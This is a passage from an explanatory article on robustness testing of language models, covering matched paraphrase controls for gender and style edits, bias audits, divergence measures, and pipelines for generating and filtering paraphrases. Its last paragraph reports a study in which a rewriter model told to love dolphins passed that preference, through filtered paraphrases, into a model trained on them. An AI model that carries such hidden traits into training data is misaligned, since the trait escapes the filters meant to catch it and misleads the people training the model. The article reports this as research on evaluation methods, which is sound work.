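2. The model's answer changed.
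3. So the model's answer depends on the employee's gender.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because the argument also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the model would have kept its answer if given the original text again. The second is that it would have kept its answer after another edit of the same size that didn't change the gender. A tester can check the first by submitting the same text repeatedly, which gives the noise floor. Checking the second requires a comparison that tests of this kind have typically left out, according to *Compared to What?*, by Zihao Yang and colleagues.

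Their first experiment uses MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They removed questions in which gender matters medically and questions that don't ask for a diagnosis, which left 919. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answer of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 14.9% of them. Rewording one randomly chosen sentence without changing the gender changed the answer on 14.1%. The difference, about 137 questions against 130, could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.27).

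In a 70-billion-parameter model, the gender swap flipped 7.4% of answers and the rewording flipped 6.0%, a significant difference (*p* = 0.04). Gender did have some effect beyond wording, but it was only 1.4 percentage points. A tester who measured only the gender swap would have thought the effect was about five times as large.

### One edit, many changes

The gender swap in the Keller text also makes the pronouns ambiguous. In the original, "He asked her to sign them anyway. She refused", it is clear who refused. After the swap the passage reads "He asked him to sign them anyway. He refused", and by the last sentence a reader may wonder whether Keller or the manager cleared his desk. A model that changes its answer might be responding to gender or to the ambiguity about who left.

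Cleaner edits have side effects too. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tran notes that an edit that preserves meaning can still split familiar words into rare fragments or shift the model's attention from one part of the text to another. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) raises the broader concern that changing one feature of a text can also change its topic and meaning.

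Statisticians who study cause and effect call an intervention a *compound treatment* if people can carry it out in many ways. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) gives "prevention of obesity" as an example. Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2012), in *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, imagine a trial that assigns people to cycle 30 miles a week and records who loses weight. Some participants ride on hills and others on the flat, but the researchers don't know this. Some people would lose weight only on the hills, where they have to work hard, and others only on the flat, where they would ride faster. For these people, cycling has no single effect on weight loss, because the effect depends on the terrain.

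VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, state the condition under which the versions do not matter. Let *Y*ⱼ(*a*, *k*) be the outcome for person *j* who receives treatment *a* in version *k*. The condition is

*Y*ⱼ(*a*, *k*) = *Y*ⱼ(*a*, *k*′) for every person *j* and any two versions *k* and *k*′,

and its name is *treatment variation irrelevance*. In a perturbation test, *j* is a base text, *a* is a fact such as "the patient is female", *k* is the wording that expresses it, and *Y* is the model's answer. A model whose answers change with the wording violates the condition.

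One remedy is to define the treatment more narrowly, for instance as surgery by one named surgeon. But patients often can't choose who operates on them, and VanderWeele and Hernan point out that the average over surgeons may then be more relevant. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) similarly defines the effect of mentioning a candidate's military service as an average over the other features of the candidate's description, which can't be calculated from a single edited pair.

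Neither remedy removes the effect of wording, because nobody can tell a model a patient's gender without choosing some words. Yang and colleagues therefore ask only whether the targeted edit changes the answers more than a harmless edit of the same size.

### Building the matched control

A *matched control* is a harmless edit that changes about as many tokens as the perturbation under study. The researchers made theirs as follows:

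1. Count the fewest token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the base text into the perturbed one, and divide by the number of tokens in the base text.
2. Ask a language model, GPT-5.2, to paraphrase the base text, keeping the meaning and changing the same share of tokens.
3. Measure the result, report the figure back to GPT-5.2 and let it try again, up to 50 times, until the share is within half a percentage point of the target.
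4. If no attempt comes that close, keep the nearest one that does not exceed the target.
5. Put the same question to the model under test with the base text, the perturbed text and the paraphrase, and compare how far each edit moved the answer.

One 58-token patient description comes from a 28-year-old woman ("28F") whose arms sometimes ache after she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token, or 1.7% of the text. The matched paraphrase also changes one token, turning "somewhat intense ache" into "fairly intense ache".

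The control paraphrase needs to change about as much text as the edit being tested, because larger rewordings change more answers. Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 patient descriptions at five levels, from 5% of the tokens to 60%, and asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each patient could manage at home. The share of answers that changed rose from 6% at the lowest level to 14% at the highest. When the question was whether the patient should see a clinician, it rose from 5% to 13%. Comparing a gender swap that changes 3% of the tokens with a paraphrase that changes 20% would therefore make the swap look harmless, and comparing a heavy rewrite with a one-word synonym change would make the rewrite look damaging.

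For gender edits, 196 of 200 paraphrases were within the tolerance. Edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens were much harder to match. Only 43 of 196 paraphrases were within the tolerance, and the others fell short by an average of 27 points. One edit, meant to make the sneezing patient sound more expressive, added so much text that it took 222 token operations, while the best paraphrase after 50 attempts reached 142.

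### Changes too small to flip an answer

A flip rate does not count changes that stay on one side of the threshold, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.9 on the Keller text to 0.6 after an edit. If the tester can read the probabilities, two standard measures can detect such a change.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the original distribution *P* to the new one *Q* is the sum, over the possible answers, of *P* × log₂(*P*/*Q*). Here that is

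0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4) = 0.53 − 0.20 = 0.33.

It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It also depends on the direction of the comparison: from *Q* to *P* it is 0.45. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* removes both inconveniences by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, *M*, which here gives "yes" 0.75 and "no" 0.25:

½ × KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ × KL(*Q*‖*M*) = ½ × 0.105 + ½ × 0.078 = 0.09.

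The Jensen–Shannon divergence always lies between 0 and 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms. An edit that lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.55 to 0.45 flips the answer but produces a divergence of only 0.007.

For each base text, the tester computes the divergence for the targeted edit and subtracts the divergence for the matched paraphrase. The tester then uses a paired *t*-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

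Neither divergence records whether the answer moved toward yes or toward no. If the tester expects a particular direction, a *signed regression* can test for it. Let *d* be +1 when the edit makes a person female and −1 when it makes a person male. Let Δ be the model's score on the perturbed text minus its score on the matched paraphrase, with scores in log-odds, the logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's. The equation is

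Δ = β × *d* + error,

and β is the shift that goes with a change to female. If a swap to female lowers the score by 0.6 and a swap to male raises it by 0.4, β is (−0.6 − 0.4)/2 = −0.5. Both swaps also share a shift of −0.1, which has nothing to do with the direction of the change and cancels out.

### MedPerturb with a control added

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether medically irrelevant details sway language models more than they sway clinicians. For this comparison, a language model edited 100 patient descriptions by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hedges such as "maybe", or adding colorful language such as "wow" and "really". Four models and a panel of medical students answered three yes/no questions about each version: whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, and needed a resource such as a lab test.

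The researchers measured stability by *mutual information*, which is how much knowing the answer to the base text reduces uncertainty about the answer to the edited one. The human panel scored higher than the models, and they concluded that gender and style edits influence models more than people.

A weakness of mutual information here is that its maximum depends on how evenly the answers divide. Someone who never changes an answer scores 1 bit if they say yes to half of the patients, but only 0.08 bits if they say yes to 99 in 100. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a test or other resource, so part of the gap may come from their uneven answers.

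Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B with matched paraphrases. Four edits, three questions, five measures (flip rate, mutual information, a correlation between the two sets of answers, and the two divergences) and two models make 120 tests. Because they tested 12 combinations of edit and question at a time, they required a *p*-value below about 0.004. Five tests passed, all for colorful language on the smaller model, and they covered only two of the questions. On the question about managing at home, colorful language flipped 17 percentage points more answers than the paraphrases did. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on either model. Half of the paraphrases for colorful language reached at least 97% of the target size, but some fell well short, which makes finding an effect more likely.

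The result depends heavily on the control. As an alternative control, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence before the base text, about a family member coming to the appointment. Colorful language flipped answers about managing at home more often than this control did, by 26 percentage points on the smaller model and 10 on the larger one. But one added sentence changes far fewer tokens than the style edits do, so much of this gap probably comes from the difference in the size of the edits. The gender edits had no significant effect relative to this control either.

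The re-analysis included no clinicians, so clinicians may still be more stable than models. But it weakens the explanation that models react to gender and tone *in particular*. A model that reacts to almost any rewording would also look less stable than a clinician.

A follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested five models on 6,232 versions of patient cases. Because an edit might also change the medical facts, the researchers repeated the analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. On these, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. Without a matched paraphrase, these falls could still come from general sensitivity to rewording. DeepSeek's results over all cases fit that explanation, since its accuracy fell by more than 12 points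 under each of the four edits, whether the edit concerned gender or tone.

### Direction matters in audits of bias

Yang and colleagues also re-examined two tests for discrimination. In one, DiscrimEval, the model makes a yes/no decision about a person of stated age, race and gender in each of 70 scenarios. They compared a white 60-year-old man with 14 other profiles. On Llama 3.1 70B, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average, but none of the 14 profile changes had a significantly larger effect than its matched paraphrase.

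That null result is weaker than it looks because none of the measures records direction. Suppose a change of race raises the score by 1 in every scenario, while paraphrases raise it by 1 in half the scenarios and lower it by 1 in the rest. Both edits move the scores equally far, so the DiscrimEval comparison cannot distinguish them, even though only the change of race consistently favors one group. The researchers did not run the signed regression here because each comparison sets one profile against a single reference, so there is no pair of opposite swaps.

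A new analysis used Q-Pain, a set of 50 patient descriptions that tests for bias in pain treatment. An earlier study had found that GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, refused treatment more often to some groups, especially Asian men. In the new analysis, 5 of 28 comparisons between groups were significant, and in four of those five a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. Two significant effects can differ in size, so a regression that compares them directly is better evidence. In that regression, changing a patient from White to Asian lowered the log-odds of treatment by 0.087 relative to adding an irrelevant sentence (*p* < 0.001), but by only 0.004 relative to a matched paraphrase (*p* = 0.43).

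### Can the method find a real effect?

So many null results could mean that the control is too strict. To check, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The flip rate was 87% on Llama 3.1 8B and 96% on the 70B model, far above the rate for matched paraphrases, and all five measures detected the effect. As a negative control, they asked the same question but made the patient one year older instead of changing the gender. On the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was just significant (*p* = 0.046), which is unsurprising among five tests at the 5% level.

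An effect of 87% is easy to detect, so these checks provide little evidence about smaller ones. The researchers simulated edits of known strength by adding random shifts to the models' real scores. The two divergences detected moderate effects reliably, while the flip rate and mutual information detected effects at close to the 5% rate expected by chance.

A test on real biographies found a small effect. The researchers took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from the Bias in Bios collection, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, and asked two Qwen3 models which profession each person had. Swapping a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on both models, a shift that chance could not plausibly explain. For an undecided model, this would cut the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But the models were rarely undecided,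 as the log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 units between biographies. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the gender swap therefore flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did, so a tester who looked only at flips might have called the model unbiased.

On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the 8-billion-parameter model's excess flip rate was no longer significant (*p* = 0.09), but the divergences and the regression still detected the effect.

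### Why the noise floor is not enough

A simpler test uses only the noise floor and needs no paraphrases. Yang and colleagues tried this on the MedPerturb texts. For each question, they collected ten answers on the original text and ten on the edited version, then measured the divergence between the two sets. Next they pooled the 20 answers, split them at random into two groups of ten, and measured the divergence again. They repeated the random split 10,000 times to see how much divergence chance alone produces.

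Four edits, three questions and two models give 24 combinations. The table shows the number of questions, out of three, on which each edit had a significant effect, first compared with the noise floor and then with the matched paraphrase on at least one measure.

| Edit | 8B: noise floor | 8B: paraphrase | 70B: noise floor | 70B: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
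| Gender removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedges added | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Colorful language | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Fourteen effects exceeded the noise floor, but 12 of them failed the paraphrase control. The noise floor accounts for random variation between repeated answers, and the paraphrase control accounts for sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model answers yes nine times in ten on the original text, but only five times in ten after either a gender swap or a paraphrase. Enough repeated answers would show that the swap had a real effect, but the paraphrase is needed to show that a change of wording alone could have had the same effect.

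Some of the 12 effects may have dropped out because the paraphrase test differs from the noise-floor test in more than its control. The noise-floor test checks whether two sets of sampled answers differ at all. The paraphrase test checks whether one change is larger than another, which is harder to establish. It also uses other measures, two based on probabilities read directly from the model and three based on a majority vote over three sampled answers. The researchers did not try to separate the effect of the stricter test from that of the new control.

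The noise floor also varies between models. On the question about managing at home, the gender swap moved both models' answers by almost the same amount (divergences of 0.020 and 0.019). The effect was significant only for the 70B model, whose repeated answers varied less than half as much as the other model's.

### What a null result leaves open

A paraphrase may change the meaning. In a medical description, "fairly intense" may not mean quite the same as "somewhat intense", and a model that responds to the difference isn't responding to wording alone. Such changes in meaning make the control's effect larger than pure sensitivity to wording, so the targeted edit needs a larger effect to exceed it. This makes a positive result more convincing and a null result less so. Paraphrases that change the text less than intended can make the control's effect too small, which weakens a positive result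 and strengthens a null one.

Small samples are a more serious limitation. The MedPerturb re-analysis used 100 descriptions, whereas the test that found a shift of half a log-odds unit used 4,472 biographies. Even with 919 questions, the MedQA test could have missed a real effect. The excess of 0.8 points and its *p*-value imply a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the true excess for the smaller model could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to +3 points, a range that includes the 1.4 points found on the larger model. A confidence interval for the excess is more informative than "not significant" because it shows this range.

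The models tested are open-weight systems of modest size, well behind the best now available. The larger ones changed their answers less often in most of these tests, so the figures probably don't apply to current models, but tests of current models still need a control.

Many companies don't reveal token probabilities for their models, and the probability of the next token means little for free-text answers. A tester can still estimate how often each answer occurs by running the same prompt repeatedly. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) does this with ten runs per prompt to measure how much an answer depends on one segment of the text. If the usual answer appears in nine runs of the original and six runs without the segment, the score is (0.9 − 0.6)/0.9 = 0.33. Increases count as zero, so random variation alone makes the average score positive. A tester who uses this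 measure should compute the same score for a harmless edit and subtract it. Ten runs measure frequency only in steps of 10 percentage points, so detecting small shifts takes more runs or more texts.

### Controls for masking, shuffling and genre

The natural control for masking a name is to replace it with another name. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency-room triage, includes a condition that replaces a patient's name with another from the same gender and racial group ("Keisha" with "Aaliyah") and changes nothing else. In the Keller text, "Sofia Brandt" could serve as the control for the tag "[PERSON-1]", since both edits fall in the same places. If the tag flips more answers than the new name does, disruption in those places can't be the whole explanation. This control doesn't work for a famous person, because changing the name also removes the link to any information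 about that person from the model's training data. The tester then needs an edit of similar size elsewhere in the text.

Shuffling adds no words, but a moved sentence enters the token count as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another. Matching a paraphrase to that count would mean rewriting much of the text. A better control is to move the same number of sentences without changing the order of events or what the pronouns refer to. This isn't possible with the Keller text as it stands, because each sentence depends on the one before. The tester could add a few neutral sentences about the office to the base text and move only those.

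A genre shift has no natural matched edit. Turning the Keller text into a personnel memo changes nearly every token, along with the layout and the length. The closest control is an equally thorough rewrite in the original genre by the same rewriter, but this still cannot separate the effect of the memo's content from that of its headings and stock phrases. In paraphrase tests, the usual control is itself the perturbation under study. The tester can instead compare the result with the noise floor and check whether heavier rewording changes more answers.

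## How paraphrases are produced and checked

A paraphrase test assumes that both versions of a text mean the same thing. If a pair differs in meaning, the model under test may have changed its answer for a good reason, and the tester will record a sensible response as fragility. Careful testers therefore list what must not change, prompt a language model (the *rewriter*) for several versions of each base text, filter out bad versions with software, and have people check a sample. They then freeze the set so that every model receives the same wording.

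### What must stay fixed

For the Keller text, and the question of whether she lost her job over the figures, the list might look like this:

| Must stay fixed | In the base text | A rewording that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Maria Keller, Halvor Foods | "An employee of a food company" |
| Numbers and dates | Monday, Friday | "Some weeks later" |
| Events | She refused | "She hesitated" |
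| Negation | He asked her to sign | "He asked her not to sign" |
| Certainty | She told him the figures were wrong | "She suspected the figures were wrong" |
| What the text leaves open | Why she cleared her desk | "By Friday he had fired her" |

The paraphrase may change the vocabulary, grammar, sentence length and sentence breaks, but the question and its answer options stay the same word for word. The last row is easy to overlook. The base text never reports a dismissal, so a paraphrase that reports one states a fact the model would otherwise have to infer.

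*Brittlebench* uses a looser standard, accepting any edit that preserves the label and removes nothing needed to reach the answer. This allows larger changes, such as dropping the names of the days, but the resulting paraphrases are safe to use only with the question the tester had in mind.

### Four kinds of paraphrase

Word substitution keeps the sentence structure and replaces single words, so that "She refused" becomes "She declined". Ordinary software can do this with a thesaurus, but it can change the meaning of idioms. For example, "She cleared her desk" can mean that she left her job, but replacing "cleared" with "tidied" loses that meaning.

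Syntactic change keeps most of the words but changes the grammar. In the passive, the last sentence becomes "By Friday her desk had been cleared", which omits who cleared it.

Free rewording lets the rewriter choose what to change and alters words and grammar together. The changes are often large but not necessarily varied. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 for paraphrases without further instructions, then sorted the results with automatic rules. Most were classified as formal style or synonym substitution, and very few as preposition changes, though the rules make many mistakes, so these proportions are rough. Their own system, AUGMENT, requests one kind of change at a time: prepositions, synonyms, grammatical voice, formal style or African American English. A tester can then see which kind of change accompanies a drop in performance.

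Back-translation translates the text into another language and back. If that language has no idiom like "cleared her desk", the phrase may return as "tidied up her desk". Tran includes back-translation in *perturber* and notes that a more distant language produces more drift, so the choice of language controls the strength of the paraphrase.

### Prompting the rewriter

An instruction for the Keller text could read:

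> Reword the passage. Keep every name, day and event, and keep the events in the same order. Keep each statement as certain as it is now, and don't add any reasons. Return only five versions, best first.

The words "and nothing else" are there because rewriters often add remarks. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) lists paraphrases that got past the paper's filter, including one about torn envelopes that begins with "Sure!"

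Without guidance, a rewriter tends to make the same few changes, so Faghih and colleagues gave theirs, GPT-4.1-mini, a hint with each request. Some hints were about structure, such as reordering the clauses or avoiding the original's key nouns. Others specified a tone, such as formal, casual or confident. Paraphrases written to a tone need checking, because a "confident" version of a hedged sentence may lose the hedge. The prompt in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* included an instruction to avoid negations, which would exclude "She would not sign" as a paraphrase of "She refused".

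AUGMENT takes up to five candidates in order of preference and keeps the first one that passes its filters. If none passes, the original sentence stays in the set. These unchanged items pull the measured effect toward zero, so a tester who follows this practice should report how many there are. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, collected ten candidates from each of two rewriters built by different companies, which makes the set less dependent on a single model.

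A less capable model is sometimes the better choice for rewriting text. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini for paraphrases but the older GPT-4o-mini for typos, because stronger models tended to correct spelling mistakes when asked to insert them.

### Running two candidates through the filters

Suppose the rewriter returns this version of the Keller text:

> Maria Keller let her manager at Halvor Foods know on Monday that the figures were wrong. He wanted her signature on them all the same. She would not give it. By Friday she had emptied her desk.

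A second candidate is identical except that its third sentence reads "She hesitated." A good pipeline should keep the first candidate and reject this one, because someone who hesitates may sign in the end, and then the figures no longer explain why she left.

Faghih and colleagues first remove candidates that barely differ from the original, a step that does not check meaning. They count the words that the two texts share, divide by the length of the shorter text, and discard any candidate that scores 80% or higher. Both candidates share 24 of the base text's 31 words, or 77%, so both pass.

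*Embedding similarity* comes closer to measuring meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists is near 1 if the model represents the texts as nearly alike. Chataigner and colleagues require at least 0.75, Stepanova and colleagues 0.7, and *SPARTA* (2025) 0.825, each with a different embedding model, so the thresholds aren't comparable. The check catches candidates that are off topic. It is less reliable at catching small changes that alter the meaning, because the score describes the whole passage. The two Keller candidates differ in one short sentence out of four and may well get almost the same score. One of AUGMENT's faulty paraphrases passed in a similar way after "the family with young kids" became "the family for young kids".

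*Entailment* is a stricter test. A model estimates how likely it is that one text follows from another, and the tester runs it in both directions. Checking whether the original follows from the paraphrase tests for omissions, and checking the reverse tests for additions. Faghih and colleagues require a probability of at least 0.75 in each direction. The paraphrase "She hesitated" should fail in both directions if the original says she refused, since a person can do either without the other. An entailment model can miss a small change in a long passage, so it helps to compare sentence by sentence when the paraphrase hasn't merged sentences.

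Stepanova and colleagues check for *contradiction* instead and discard a paraphrase if either text probably contradicts the other. This requirement is much weaker. Hesitating doesn't contradict refusing, so the faulty Keller text could pass, and so could a paraphrase that left out the refusal.

A *judge model* is a language model that compares the two texts directly. Faghih and colleagues prompt theirs to answer only yes or no to whether the texts are interchangeable and carry the same assumptions. A judge can detect that "hesitated" changes the story, but its strictness depends on the definition it is given. *SPARTA* found that a common definition of paraphrase, "alternative expressions of the same meaning", was too broad for reliable automatic checking. Its remedies included a more detailed prompt and accepting only paraphrases with the top score of 5. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) validated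 its judge against human similarity ratings and set the threshold at 4 out of 5, the rating for very similar sentences with minor differences. That threshold may be too lenient for an inference test, where a minor difference can change the answer.

Judges also make obvious mistakes. In Tran's evaluation, Llama 3.3 70B accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

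A model that judges its own paraphrases may repeat any misreading it made when writing them. GPT-4.1-mini both wrote and judged the paraphrases for Faghih and colleagues, and it was also one of the 13 models they tested. GPT-4o wrote and judged those in *Brittlebench*. Chataigner and colleagues avoided part of the problem by not testing either of the two models that wrote their paraphrases.

A second judge helps more when its errors differ from the first one's. If each judge misses 10% of the faulty paraphrases, only 1% get past both when their errors are unrelated, but almost 10% do when they miss mostly the same ones. A judge from another company, with different training data, is therefore a better choice than a newer model from the same family, though the two-judge checks described below all used OpenAI models.

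### How often the checks go wrong

AUGMENT gives the most detailed evidence on individual paraphrases. Two annotators rated each of 4,452 paraphrases of short scenes from BBQ, a test of social bias, and a third broke ties. A paraphrase counted as valid if it made only the requested change, sounded natural and kept the meaning. AUGMENT then compares these ratings with its automatic filter, which combines embedding similarity, a check for the requested change, and a test of whether a small language model assigns the paraphrase a much lower probability than the original.

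| Kind of paraphrase | Valid, GPT-4o | Valid, DeepSeek | Valid among those the filter accepted | Valid ones that the filter kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 82% | 65% | 89% | 91% |
| Synonyms | 77% | 62% | 67% | 91% |
| Active/passive | 33% | 39% | 43% | 72% |
| Formal style | 92% | 89% | 93% | 90% |
| African American English | 72% | 76% | 83% | 76% |

The filter worked well for prepositions. It seems not to have helped with synonyms, since about 70% of all candidates were valid and only 67% of the accepted ones were. For changes between active and passive voice, it raised the share of valid paraphrases from roughly 37% to 43%, so most of those it accepted were still faulty. These figures somewhat overstate how well the filter works, because the researchers tuned its thresholds on the same human judgments.

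Many of the invalid paraphrases only made an extra change or sounded odd, which would not spoil a paraphrase test. Combining the validity rates with the reasons for rejection shows that about 9% of GPT-4o's synonym paraphrases and 20% of DeepSeek's changed the meaning, compared with 2% and 4% of their formal-style paraphrases. Substituting synonyms is riskier than it looks because a model that must replace words without changing the structure soon runs out of good replacements. For example, DeepSeek changed "needed a new roommate" to "needed a novel lodger".

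The naturalness check is also biased. It lowered accuracy on African American English more than any other check did, perhaps because the small model was trained on little text in the dialect and rated ordinary sentences as improbable. A tester who relies on such a check may remove sentences worded the way the test was meant to cover.

Gisler and colleagues measured how closely two language models agree when judging paraphrases. GPT-4.1 nano paraphrased neutral statements on everyday subjects and hostile statements about dolphins or eagles. GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or below. GPT-5-mini then scored the same paraphrases and rejected only 1.1% to 2.1% of those GPT-4o-mini had accepted.

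Some of the errors it found were serious. One paraphrase turned "Many ecosystems would benefit more from reallocating dolphin budgets" into a call to redirect funds *towards* dolphins. Another changed dolphins that sickened the speaker into dolphins that fell ill.

The judges disagreed much more about the rejected paraphrases. GPT-5-mini, the second judge, would have accepted 8% to 9% of the rejected neutral ones and 35% to 52% of the rejected hostile ones. In the worst case, the first judge had rejected almost half of the paraphrases that the second would have accepted. The second judge had a different prompt for the hostile sentences, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers read paraphrases that the second judge had flagged, but no human raters checked the whole set. The 1% to 2% therefore measures disagreement between two OpenAI models and could understate the real error rate.

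### What human raters add

Human raters can apply the tester's own standard, but they need precise instructions. For *Hallucination-R1* (2026), at least three graduate students rated each of 500 pairs of questions. They were told to accept a pair only if the paraphrase preserved the key entities, relations, conditions and intent. They did not see any model's answers, which is good practice because a rater who knows that the answer changed between the two questions may look harder for a fault in the paraphrase.

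Raters can also click through a long list without reading it. Stepanova and colleagues guarded against this by mixing ten deliberately wrong pairs into each set of 90. Native speakers of English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese accepted between 91.2% and 97.5% of the real paraphrases, depending on the language.

Annotators agree less about some kinds of paraphrase than others. In AUGMENT, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was between 0.75 and 0.79 for formal style but only 0.16 to 0.23 for synonyms. In one disputed item, the original said two people had "missed a lot of work lately" and the paraphrase said they had "avoided" it. One annotator saw a change of meaning and the other did not. An automatic filter can't be much more accurate than the verdicts it is measured against, so disagreement between annotators may partly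 explain its poor result on synonyms.

### Whether findings survive a stricter filter

Faghih and colleagues applied their pipeline to two public sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500. Their central measure, the *mismatch rate*, is the share of questions on which a model's most frequent result across all wordings differs from its result on the original wording. It reached 23% for some models even where average accuracy hardly changed.

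To check whether bad paraphrases were responsible, five people judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing". They agreed with the pipeline on 98.0% of the pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K.

The researchers then added a second judge and kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that both judges accepted. Agreement with the human raters rose to about 97.7%. Some of the mismatch rates:

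| Model | One judge | With GPT-5.4-mini added | With GPT-5 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.7% | 11.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.7% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 17.7% | 19.2% | 18.8% |
| *Average paraphrases per problem* | *8.4* | *4.4* | *7.3* |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings do not depend on the filter. This holds for the weaker models, whose rates barely change, but for the three strongest models in the table, adding GPT-5 removed between 28% and 49% of the mismatches. The counts are small (GPT-4.1 went from about 30 problems to about 20), but the pattern is expected. A model that handles valid paraphrases almost perfectly has few failures left, so faulty paraphrases account for a larger share of them.

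The number of paraphrases a judge removes is a poor guide to how well it cleans the set. GPT-5.4-mini removed about half of them and GPT-5 about one in seven, yet the strong models' mismatch rates fell further with GPT-5. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a majority over the four wordings GPT-5.4-mini left is less stable than one over the seven GPT-5 left, and that alone can produce more mismatches.

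### Correcting a result for invalid pairs

If a tester knows roughly how many invalid pairs remain, simple arithmetic can remove their effect. Let *f* be the flip rate over all pairs, *i* the share of invalid pairs, and *q* the flip rate among the invalid ones. The flip rate among valid pairs is then

(*f* − *i* × *q*) / (1 − *i*).

Suppose that 12% of pairs flip, 5% are invalid, and 60% of the invalid ones flip. Invalid pairs that flip are then 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 of all pairs, or a quarter of the flips. Excluding the invalid pairs gives a corrected flip rate of (0.12 − 0.03)/0.95, or about 9.5%.

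The same faulty pairs distort the flip rate far more for a stronger model. If only 4% of its pairs flip and the invalid ones still contribute 3 points, the corrected rate is 0.01/0.95, or about 1%, so the reported rate is about four times too high. A paraphrase set that was good enough for testing the models of a few years ago may therefore contain too many invalid pairs for testing current ones.

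The estimate of *i* is usually rough. If raters find five invalid pairs in a random sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. With *q* held at 60%, the corrected flip rate could then be anywhere from 11% down to 6%. The estimate of *q* would also rest on only those five pairs. It is more efficient for raters to check every flipped pair and a random sample of the unflipped ones, in mixed order and without seeing the model's answers. In a set of 200 pairs with 24 flips, they might check all 24 flipped pairs and 50 unflipped ones. The raters then count the invalid flips directly, and the sample is needed only to estimate how many unflipped pairs are invalid.

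### Filters that keep only timid paraphrases

Tightening every threshold reduces the number of invalid pairs but also discards some valid ones. A paraphrase's similarity score falls as it departs further from the original, even if it is faithful. In one AUGMENT scene, a candidate "completely bombed" part of a job interview. Human raters accepted the formal version, which called the candidate "unsuccessful in that section", but the filter discarded it because its embedding similarity was below 0.75.

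Strict filtering can have a large effect on the result. For example, if half of 1,000 valid paraphrases are light rewordings that flip 5% of answers and the other half are bold ones that flip 15%, the true flip rate is 10%. A filter that keeps 95% of the light ones and 40% of the bold ones leaves 675, of which about 54 flip the answer. The measured rate is then 8%, even though every paraphrase the filter removed was valid. For this reason, Faghih and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds.

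A test should therefore report how far its paraphrases depart from the originals. Tran reports edit distance, the share of a text that has changed, alongside the judge's verdict, because a judge's approval means little when the paraphrases are near-copies. Tran rejected embedding similarity for this purpose because it correlated with the judge's verdicts (rank correlation 0.57) and so partly measured the same thing. Stepanova and colleagues measure variety with Self-BLEU, the average overlap of words and phrases among the paraphrases of one sentence. It runs from 0 to 1, with lower values for more varied sets, and theirs ranged from 0.36 in Russian to 0.5 in Chinese. Reporting the flip rate separately for light and bold paraphrases is better still, and also shows readers what a stricter filter would have hidden.

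### The rewriter's own style

Even when a model's paraphrase preserves the meaning of a human original perfectly, the two texts still differ in who wrote them. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had four language models summarise BBC news articles in one or two sentences. They fed these summaries and the BBC's own into the same models and recorded the models' internal activity. Given one machine summary and one human summary, a simple classifier trained on that activity could tell which was which at least 98.5% of the time.

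Gisler and colleagues found that such traces can affect a model trained on the paraphrases. They instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences that had nothing to do with animals. They then trained a second copy on 10,000 paraphrases that had passed every filter. It named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from an uninstructed rewriter.

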